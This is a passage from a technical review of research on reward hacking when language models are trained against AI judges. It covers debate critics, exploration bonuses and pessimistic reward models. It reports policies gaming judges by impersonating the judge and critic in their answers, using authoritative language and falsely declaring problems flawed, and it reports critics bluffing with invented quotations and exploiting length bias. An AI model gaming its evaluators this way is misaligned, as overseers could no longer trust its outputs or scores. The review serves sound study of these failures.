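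Liu and colleagues interpret the same results more favorably, concluding that supervising a judge's reasoning, and not just its final score, can be critical to making the judge effective. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right because its only measure of quality is other models' verdicts. Human ratings of answers from before and after the sharp rise would show whether the policies had improved at all before they found the trick.

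Judges can share a weakness without one having learned from another. Zhou found that errors learned against one judge could fool judges from other developers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, showed that judges can also share the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. The judges scored immediately, without reasoning first or seeing a reference answer, but the researchers had an answer key to check the results.

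Judges from four developers all treated correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, as doubtful. Llama policies trained with these judges and a strict cut-off for acceptance refused to name 89% to 98% of the former capitals they could name before training, compared with at most 6% of the present-day capitals. Training had not removed this knowledge, because the policies gave the right capital in 95% of the cases they had refused when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

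Rejecting four correct answers was enough to cause this. The Llama policy correctly answered only 12 questions about former capitals among the 750 training questions. Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections, then changed only the verdicts on these 12 answers. The policy refused to answer 31% of the test questions about former capitals when none of the 12 answers was rejected, and 85% when four were.

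The usual safeguards did not help. When one of the four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges therefore caused the same kind of loss. Total accuracy and the overall refusal rate also looked normal compared with a control that rejected answers at random. The researchers found the problem by sorting the refusals by question type and comparing them with the answer key.

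For open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges, updating their prompts and rubrics, and training them on manipulative answers. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that combining judges can't expose an error that all of them endorse.

### Later experiments

A later experiment seems to contradict the evidence that reasoning judges are better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies to write stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the judges that reasoned first agreed better with the gold judge on prepared story pairs. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with judges that answered without reasoning reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on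 the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of head-to-head contests. In three of the eight matched comparisons, the difference was within the margin of error.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more Elo points between their peak and the end of training, an average of 130 compared with 60 for the others. Training a reasoning judge for longer could even lead to a worse policy. A 4B judge that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of story pairs produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge, which agreed on 82.3%.

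The two studies may conflict because their gold judges worked differently. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned before scoring, and their successful judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered without reasoning first, so their reasoning judges had no gold reasoning to learn from. They trained these judges with GRPO alone, much like the reasoning judges that failed in Liu and colleagues' study. In both studies, the policies with the highest gold scores were trained with the judges that worked most like the gold judge.

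Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that their gold judge and the judges that answered at once share preferences inherited from their original models, but they did not test it. They had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. In 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance, it preferred the story from training with judges that answered at once. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated policy's stories began with the same line, so a high gold rating did not mean varied writing. The main ratings cover only about 460 steps, too few to show a change as late as the one Liu and colleagues saw.

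Results with shorter explanations are also mixed. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and science questions with rubric judges. They compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Writing the critique after the verdict gave the best average result in 12 of 16 settings, especially with the weaker of the two judges. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty critique and then follow it. But many of the differences were small, and the final grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues' policy had fooled.

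*SLMJury* (2026) tested whether judges changed their verdicts when told to adopt a persona, such as a strict or lenient grader. The strongest judge's verdicts hardly changed, but longer reasoning sometimes made weaker judges easier to sway, possibly because it gave the persona more chances to influence them.

Training against a reasoning judge can also do easily measured damage. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that reasoned about two answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil or Malayalam before scoring them. The judge had learned from model-generated labels, and the developers had not checked it against the preferences of speakers of these languages. After training against it, the policy used the correct script in 24.5% of tasks that called for English output, down from 98.6%. It often copied the original text instead.

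## Giving the judge an opposing critic

The reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' study had only the policy's own text to help them decide whether its invented rules were real. In *debate*, the judge also sees an opponent's arguments. Two models argue against each other, and each is rewarded for winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this training method in 2018, hoping that a judge too weak to find an error could still recognize it once an opponent had pointed it out.

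Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate makes a judge harder to exploit. It did in competition mathematics, but only after they limited the length of the critic's arguments, because an unrestricted critic also exploited the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an earlier and narrower study, trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions, but it assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the training could not improve the answers themselves.

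### One policy in two roles

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, which did not clearly happen in any of Wang's pairings.

The same policy acts as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and the critic reads the solution and argues against it. Both first reason in private, and the judge sees only the text that follows. The judge then gives eight sampled verdicts on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward r is the share of verdicts that accept the answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight accept it, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

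For each training prompt, the program picks one of the two turns at random, samples several versions of it, and updates the policy using only that turn. About half of each batch therefore trains the solver and half trains the critic. After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a motivated defense attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as the solutions get better.

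A fixed judge keeps accepting a flaw no matter how common it becomes. A critic that trains alongside the solver sees the flaw more often as it spreads, and gets a higher reward whenever it persuades the judge to reject a flawed solution. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, the critic can lower a flaw's false-positive rate while the flaw's propensity rises. However, the critic gets the same reward for persuading the judge to reject a correct solution.

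### Tracking both kinds of error

Kenton and colleagues therefore needed a measure that responds to both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. They chose the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

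A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a guessing judge has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 incorrect ones. If it later accepts the same 63 correct solutions but 24 of the incorrect ones, its accuracy falls from 87% to 69%, and its MCC falls much further, from 0.69 to 0.14.

### Training without a critic

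When the policy trained against the judge alone, its accuracy on validation problems rose and then fell. Its reward kept rising, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. The policy learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed.

It also learned to write commentary as if it were the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of answers included such commentary, and by 60%, almost all did. The published solver prompt mentions both a judge and an opponent called Bob, which may have made this exploit easier to find.

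In one published example, a secretary receives nine numbered letters during the day, each placed on top of the pile, and always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 must come first after lunch. The correct total is 704, since the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The policy's solution included made-up remarks in which Bob found no flaws and the judge found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the solution.

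The judge in these runs reasoned before giving its verdict, but its visible analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. A policy's answers can thus weaken a judge's reasoning even though the judge's weights never change.

Exploits also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the reward came from verified answers, the policy earned much more on training problems than on validation problems, but this gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable prompts could teach a policy to exploit the judge everywhere.

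The researchers also tried two remedies that did not involve a critic. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, since seeing a correct solution might expose the flaws in an incorrect one. The policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited the ordinary judge, because the comparing judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the second, the policy had to write its solution as short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than with the ordinary format and then fell faster.

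### Training with a critic

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off after about 40% of training instead of falling, as it had without one.

| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

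The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, about 45% of the 4.7-point difference between the judge alone and verified answers. The evidence for this gain is weaker than the intervals suggest. The researchers treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates certainty, and they did only one run with verified answers.

Lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak because, on a task without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

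This result is harder to interpret because the runs also differed in learning rate. To keep training with two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues used a rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. At any given step, the solver had therefore learned less than the policy trained without a critic, and slower learning alone could delay exploitation. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would help settle this. There is some evidence against this explanation. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from different points in training, neither role showed consistent progress late in training. The solver also never developed the exploits seen without a critic, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

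Some exchanges worked as intended. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a certain boundary value could be reached. The critic explained in under 100 words that it could not, and the judge rejected the solution. In another, the solver's answer was correct and the critic invented an objection, but the judge checked the algebra and accepted the solution.

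The critic's instructions made little difference in the end. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but later it rarely did under either prompt. Instead it pointed out skipped steps or ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether numbers had to be real.

The reward also overrode the prompt when Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Accuracy started much lower than without that instruction but rose to a similar peak, with or without a critic, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to train away than a learned habit of deceiving.

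### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. It could hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the arguments. The policy trained without a critic exploited this judge faster than it had exploited the standard judge. Adding a critic helped, and adding a third turn, in which the solver rebutted the critique, helped more. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the standard judge and a critic. The rebuttal gave no advantage in preliminary runs with the standard judge.

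In one of these debates, the solver correctly solved a problem about two numbers with x^y = y^x. The critic urged the judge to examine a derivative closely but named no error. The solver replied that the derivative was standard, and the judge accepted the solution.

Many of the debates, however, were poorly argued. When the solver could not reply, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, it too used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The extra turn still improved accuracy.

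### Critics that exploit the judge

The results above depend on a penalty that limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques became much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. Fixed tests of length bias had given mixed results, but in these runs the critic was rewarded if length worked. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed, since a judge that rejects everything gives the solver nothing to learn from.

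They attribute the critic's success partly to the order of the turns. The critic can adapt its argument to a solution it has already read, but the solver has to write something that will survive any critique. They expect players in debate training to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though accuracy held steady.

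A word limit that prevents exploitation may also keep the judge from detecting a real mistake, because some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier competition problems, with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B as one of the judges. The solver's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Accuracy can still rise under such a judge, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

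Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' policy could already solve most of its problems, so they had to restrict its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. That may be part of the reason, but Kenton and colleagues' critic also exploited the judge until they limited how many words it could write, so the word limit may matter as much as the harder problems.

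A further experiment suggests why critics resort to persuasion. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict.

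The judge's task is also harder than spotting a faulty step. It must decide whether the final answer is correct, and a flawed derivation can still end in the right number. So once the judge finds a flaw, it may have to solve the problem itself. If it could do that reliably, a simpler remedy would be to have it commit to its own answer first.

### When a judge can use a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies the judge without training any policy. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, a second copy of it acted as a critic that agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could choose its side and earned no reward for disagreeing.

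The main comparison was with *consultancy*, in which the solver defends its answer and nobody opposes it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those three, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain on the programming problems.

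Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critique instead of testing it. When GPT-OSS-20B reached a correct verdict as judge, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because the two conditions failed together, the five pairings don't show which matters more.

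*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds mathematics. The table shows the judge's *macro-F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that weights its performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally.

| Task | Solver and critic / judge | Solution only | Solution and defense | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
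| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Programming | GPT-OSS-120B / GPT-OSS-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-120B / GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
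| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The most relevant baseline for reinforcement learning is a judge that sees only the solution, because most training runs use a judge that way. Compared with that baseline, a critique clearly helps the first three pairs of models in the table and the Qwen3.5-122B pair again in mathematics. For the GPT-OSS pair in mathematics, the judge's score rose from 0.68 with a defense to 0.75 with full debate, but it was also 0.75 with the solution alone. The critic only made up for the solver's defense, which had misled the judge.

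One critique was enough, since further rounds of argument hardly changed the verdicts. The rebuttal did help in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, but the two results are compatible because their critic had learned to bluff and their judge was much weaker.

Even the successful judges may have been following the critic more than checking it. The larger Qwen judge classified 88% of solutions correctly when the critic was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was mostly accepting the critic's verdicts. Such deference is harmless while the critic is honest and usually right, but a critic that gets more reward for every rejection can exploit it.

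Very weak judges may do better with a cooperative format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but the two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Training a critic takes extra compute and adds instability, so an untrained critic would be preferable if it worked as well. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026, using best-of-N as a stand-in for training because it takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model judged them.

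On a set of programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this, and it also reduced overfitting to the judge on formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, as a trained critic would learn to do, did not measurably improve results further. A rebuttal improved accuracy on the programming problems and on visual puzzles but reduced it on the proofs.

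Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary training runs, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. The two results may differ because best-of-N treats each problem separately. It can select a misleading solution that the policy already writes, but it can't train the policy to use a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. A frozen critic might be able to counter misleading solutions but not a trick of that kind. With only 28 problems, the best-of-N experiment could also have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

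All of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, while debate is intended mainly for tasks without them. In open-ended work, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on such work with a more powerful model as the gold check. Liu and colleagues' policies fooled this kind of check, so human readers would need to confirm any rise in its scores.

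## Training that deliberately seeks unfamiliar answers

In most of the training runs described so far, the policy tried new kinds of answers only by chance. This gave judges some protection, but it can also cause a policy to miss good answers that it rarely writes. Researchers therefore add *exploration bonuses*, which favor answers of uncertain quality. Most of this work concerns learning from preferences, with new labels arriving throughout training.

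### Why random sampling can miss the best answer

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves the point with a policy that has only two possible answers. The better one is worth 1 and the other 0.5, but the policy writes the better one with only a tiny probability ε. In each round it writes two answers and a labeller compares them. With probability (1 − ε)², both are the worse answer, so the comparison contains no information and the policy does not change. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the policy still has a 37% chance of never having tried the better answer after 5,000 rounds.

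The wait can become much longer when the KL penalty is weak. With a penalty of strength β, switching to an answer with original probability ε incurs a penalty of about β ln(1/ε). Xie and colleagues choose ε so that this penalty is at most 1/8, which leaves the better answer well worth adopting. With β = 0.01, ε can be as low as 1 in 270,000, and random sampling can fail for about 134,000 rounds. Such a small β is realistic. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant.

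This is a worst case because Xie and colleagues picked a starting policy that almost never writes the better answer. Their example also has two unrelated answers, so it leaves out a real network's ability to generalize between similar ones.

### Optimism about uncertain answers

The usual procedure fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the policy against it. Optimistic methods change the first step. They choose the reward function r that maximizes

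(fit of r to the labels) + α · max over π of J(r, π).

The fit is the log-probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model. J(r, π) is the average reward of policy π under r, minus the KL penalty. The strength of the bonus is set by α, where α = 0 gives ordinary fitting and a positive α favors reward functions under which some policy could score highly, as long as they still explain the labels reasonably well.

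The rewards of thoroughly tested answers can hardly change without spoiling the fit. An answer with few labels can receive a high reward with little effect on the fit, so the policy tries it. Either the answer turns out to be better, or the new labels lower its estimated reward.

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward would raise J without affecting the fit. Li and Yan explain that J must therefore measure reward relative to the average reward of some comparison policy. They also show that an optimistic method can get stuck when this policy is a poor match for the answers sent for labelling.

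In one of their examples, one answer is worth 1, two others are worth nothing, and the comparison policy mostly gives the good answer. The learner is uncertain how the two worthless answers compare with the good one, so it tries them and compares them with each other. These comparisons never show how either one compares with the good answer, so the uncertainty remains. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the best for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by β.

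Comparing each new answer with one from the original policy can also fail, because almost any answer beats one from a weak policy. Li and Yan propose comparing answers from the two most recent policies instead. Their results are mathematical, and they ran no experiments on language models.

### XPO's one-line version

Searching over reward functions and policies together is impractical for a large model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Yuan and colleagues used in their self-rewarding loop, avoids the problem because the policy itself implies a set of rewards. At the optimum,

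β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y) − V,

where π₀ is the original policy and V is the best penalized score attainable on the prompt. Xie and colleagues add a single term to the DPO loss and call the result XPO:

α · Σ ln π(ỹᵢ),

where the ỹᵢ are answers drawn from the original policy. Training minimizes the loss, so the new term lowers the probability of these familiar answers and leaves more for everything else. The equation above shows why this amounts to optimism. If an answer's reward stays the same and its probability falls, V must rise, which means that the policy acts as if a higher score were attainable.

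Xie and colleagues prove that XPO approaches the best policy even if the original policy almost never writes the best answers. But the number of labels required by their guarantee grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Chen and colleagues reduce this growth to the seventh power of the range for a simpler class of preference models. Their bonus favors a high estimated win rate instead of a high estimated reward, and they regularly replace the policy that supplies the opposing answers.

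### What the guarantees assume about the labels

All of these proofs assume that the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model of one fixed, true reward. Xie and colleagues explicitly allow an AI model to supply the labels.

In the theorem, however, "true reward" means whatever reward explains the labeller's choices. If a judge consistently prefers padded answers, padding is part of the true reward, and the theorem guarantees that the policy will learn to pad efficiently. The guarantee applies to real quality only if the labeller tends to prefer better answers, including among the unfamiliar ones that the bonus favors.

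Suppose ordinary answers have a quality of 0 and a reward model estimates this accurately, but it has no labels for two novel kinds of answer. One kind is good, with a real quality of 2, and the other is empty, with a real quality of −2. The model estimates both at 0, give or take 3. An optimistic learner scores each kind by the top of its range, so both novel kinds score 3 and look better than an ordinary answer. The learner tries them and gets 100 comparisons of each with ordinary answers.

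| Kind of answer | Real quality | Estimate before labelling | After labels that track quality | After labels from a biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novel and good | 2 | 0 ± 3 | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 2.0 ± 0.6 |
| Novel and empty | −2 | 0 ± 3 | −2.0 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 0.9 |

If the labels reflect quality, the good kind of answer wins about 88 of its 100 comparisons and the empty kind wins about 12. The labels correct the reward model's estimates for both kinds, and the policy learns to produce the good kind.

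Now suppose the judge treats an empty answer as if it were worth 3. Empty answers then win about 95 comparisons, and the policy adopts them. Further labels make this worse, because after 10,000 comparisons the estimate would be about 3.0 ± 0.1. The bonus has disappeared by then, but the reward model's estimate is wrong and has almost no uncertainty.

A policy that wrote each new kind of answer once in 1,000 answers would need about 100,000 answers to collect the same labels by chance. Deliberate exploration therefore finds both the good answer and the judge's mistake sooner. If nobody supplies new labels, the empty answer keeps its optimistic score of 3.

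### Ten times fewer labels at Google DeepMind

The largest reported gain from exploration comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and they simulated human labellers with a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

The experiments compared several schedules for training the reward model. The *offline* method collects all its labels on answers from the original policy, fits the reward model once and then trains the policy. The *periodic* method collects labels on the current policy's answers and retrains both models after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. The *online* method updates both models after every batch of 64 labels, so the reward model keeps learning from the policy's latest answers. These updates can correct a reward model that has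 come to disagree with the labeller, but they don't fix the labeller's own mistakes.

The full method adds exploration to online training. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the program sends one pair of them to the labeller. To choose the pair, the program uses 100 small networks that the researchers added to the reward model. Each network predicts which answer the labeller will prefer. Each also includes a random part that never changes, so the networks' predictions differ where labels are scarce. The program picks the pair on which they disagree most.

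For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label would choose between answers with different meanings. The method uses uncertainty only to select which answers to label and, unlike XPO, doesn't reward the policy for unfamiliar answers.

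Performance also collapsed suddenly partway through online training. Normally the two answers in a pair get opposite signals. If the reward model gives one a 70% chance of winning, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. The researchers prevented the collapse, without lowering the learning rate, by adding a small constant called an affirmative nudge to both signals. With a constant of 0.05, the signals would become +0.25 and −0.15.

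With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched offline training with 200,000. The paper's headline figure, a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, is extrapolated from fitted curves. Exploration alone does not account for the measured tenfold gain, because the offline method also lacks the frequent updates and the nudge.

The bigger limitation is that the same simulator produced both the labels and the win rates. If it favors long or confident answers, the policy will learn to write such answers from a tenth of the labels, and the result will look like a tenfold gain in quality. Asghari and colleagues report no check for answer length or other known biases, and no people rated the answers. In one published example, the full method solved a word problem that the offline policy got wrong, but one example can't establish a general pattern.

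### Bonuses tested with the same reward model

Smaller studies compare training with and without a bonus more directly. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using labels from another model of that size. They set the bonus to zero in the third round. The bonus raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a length-corrected chat benchmark, from 27.3 to 29.4, but they caution that changing the random seed can shift such scores by three or four points.

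Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared DPO with three kinds of bonus. Their own method, DEPO, represents each pair of answers by a vector ψ, the difference between the network's internal representations of the two. The bonus grows with

√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

where the matrix V sums up the pairs that have already received labels. In one dimension this falls roughly with the square root of the number of similar pairs, so 100 comparisons reduce it about tenfold. It measures how much evidence exists, not whether the labels were right, so it also fades for a bad answer that the judge keeps accepting.

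The table shows the results after three rounds. The researchers used a learned reward model both to label the chat training data and to determine the win rates. For programming, they trained a different model and preferred whichever program passed more tests.

| Method | Win rate by the training reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Easy programming problems solved | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
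| DPO, no bonus | 72.5% | 36.1 | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2 | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' bonus | 73.2% | 40.1 | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

The programming results are the best evidence that exploration can improve real performance, because the labels depended on whether the code worked. The gains on chat are small, and doubling the weight of DEPO's bonus reduced its win rate from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as with no bonus.

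Chen and colleagues did check for one bias, length. Policies trained with XPO or with the researchers' own bonus wrote answers about 4% longer than the policy trained without a bonus. They call this slight length exploitation and suggest that the bonus favors length because it lowers the probability of previously sampled answers. But training without a bonus accounted for most of the growth, nearly doubling the original length.

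Chen and colleagues also argue that a fair test should use the same labeller for training and evaluation, because real developers would rely on human evaluators for both. That makes sense if people supply the labels, but when a reward model replaces them, using it for both hides any exploitation of its mistakes.

Nobody appears to have measured exploitation with and without an exploration bonus against the same biased judge. The length comparison comes closest, but it covers only one bias and has no gold check to show whether the extra length was useful. A proper test could take a judge with a planted bias, like those Wang, Hao and colleagues built, and train the same policy against it with several values of α. It would have to track both when exploitation begins and the real quality of the answers, because a bonus might improve the answers and speed up exploitation in the same run.

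### Exploration as a way out of an exploit

A bonus could also reduce exploitation by helping a policy find honest answers that earn more than its current exploit. *SAGE* (2025) describes such a case, in which a model being trained to rewrite search queries got stuck copying the original query. The researchers penalized exact copies and prompted the model to look for alternatives. The reward was based on search results, not a judge's verdict, and an honest rewrite could earn more than a copy. When an exploit already earns a judge's top score, no honest answer can earn more.

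In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models played simple grid games whose rewards they could exploit. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. The researchers also tried an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for keeping its choices random. At a weight of 0.1, training broke down and the model's output became incoherent.

*CDE* (2025) warns that a bonus for surprising text can cause reward hacking, because text can be surprising and still be poor. Its method limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward and shrinks it during training. This stops a policy from relying on novelty alone for reward, but an answer that the judge wrongly accepts can still receive both the reward and the bonus.

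### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

When no further labels will arrive, many researchers recommend the opposite approach, which is to assume that unfamiliar answers are bad. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, give a method called PET. Apart from the KL penalty, which they leave out, the main change from the optimistic objective is a minus sign:

(fit of r to the labels) − α · max over π of the score of π under r,

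where the score is again relative to a reference policy. The reward model has to explain the labels while giving as little as possible to the policy that would exploit it best. Xu and colleagues use best-of-N as that policy, because choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers is simpler than training a new policy after every change to the reward model.

They tested PET on summarizing online posts, with policies and reward models of 1 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared the summaries with ones written by people. The table gives the policies' win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

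| Reward model | Trained with a KL penalty | Trained without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the policy's summaries, while training against the pessimistic one did not. This is a large improvement in robustness, but the best result is hardly better than that of an ordinary reward model with an ordinary penalty. The result also depends on a model's evaluation of answers very far from the reference policy, where a model judge may be least reliable.

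The three-answer example shows the drawback of pessimism. Both novel kinds have an estimate of 0 ± 3, so a learner that uses the bottom of each range gives them −3 and keeps writing ordinary answers. It avoids the empty kind but never learns that the other one was good. Xu and colleagues recognize this danger, and their guarantee covers only policies whose answers resemble those in the labelled data. Pessimism doesn't help with a biased labeller either, because if the labels already favor empty answers, a reward model that fits them will too.

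Optimism therefore suits training that keeps receiving trustworthy labels, while pessimism suits training on a fixed set of labels. Training against a frozen judge is closer to the fixed set, because nothing will correct the judge's mistakes on unfamiliar answers.

Both approaches also need a usable measure of uncertainty. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds and measured uncertainty as the difference between their scores. This difference had almost no correlation with the gold score on the original policy's answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on answers designed to fool one of the models (−0.70). Penalizing all disagreement would therefore add mostly noise on ordinary answers, but a very large disagreement is a good sign that an answer is poor.

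### Searching for flaws in order to repair them

Bukharin and colleagues used these large disagreements to find a reward model's blind spots and then train them away. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate attacking policy with reinforcement learning. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from a second one. The attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ is above the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt.

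If R₁ is too low, the attacker gets a much smaller reward. The weight λ is usually above 1, so training pushes the attacker toward answers that the first model scores high and the second scores very low.

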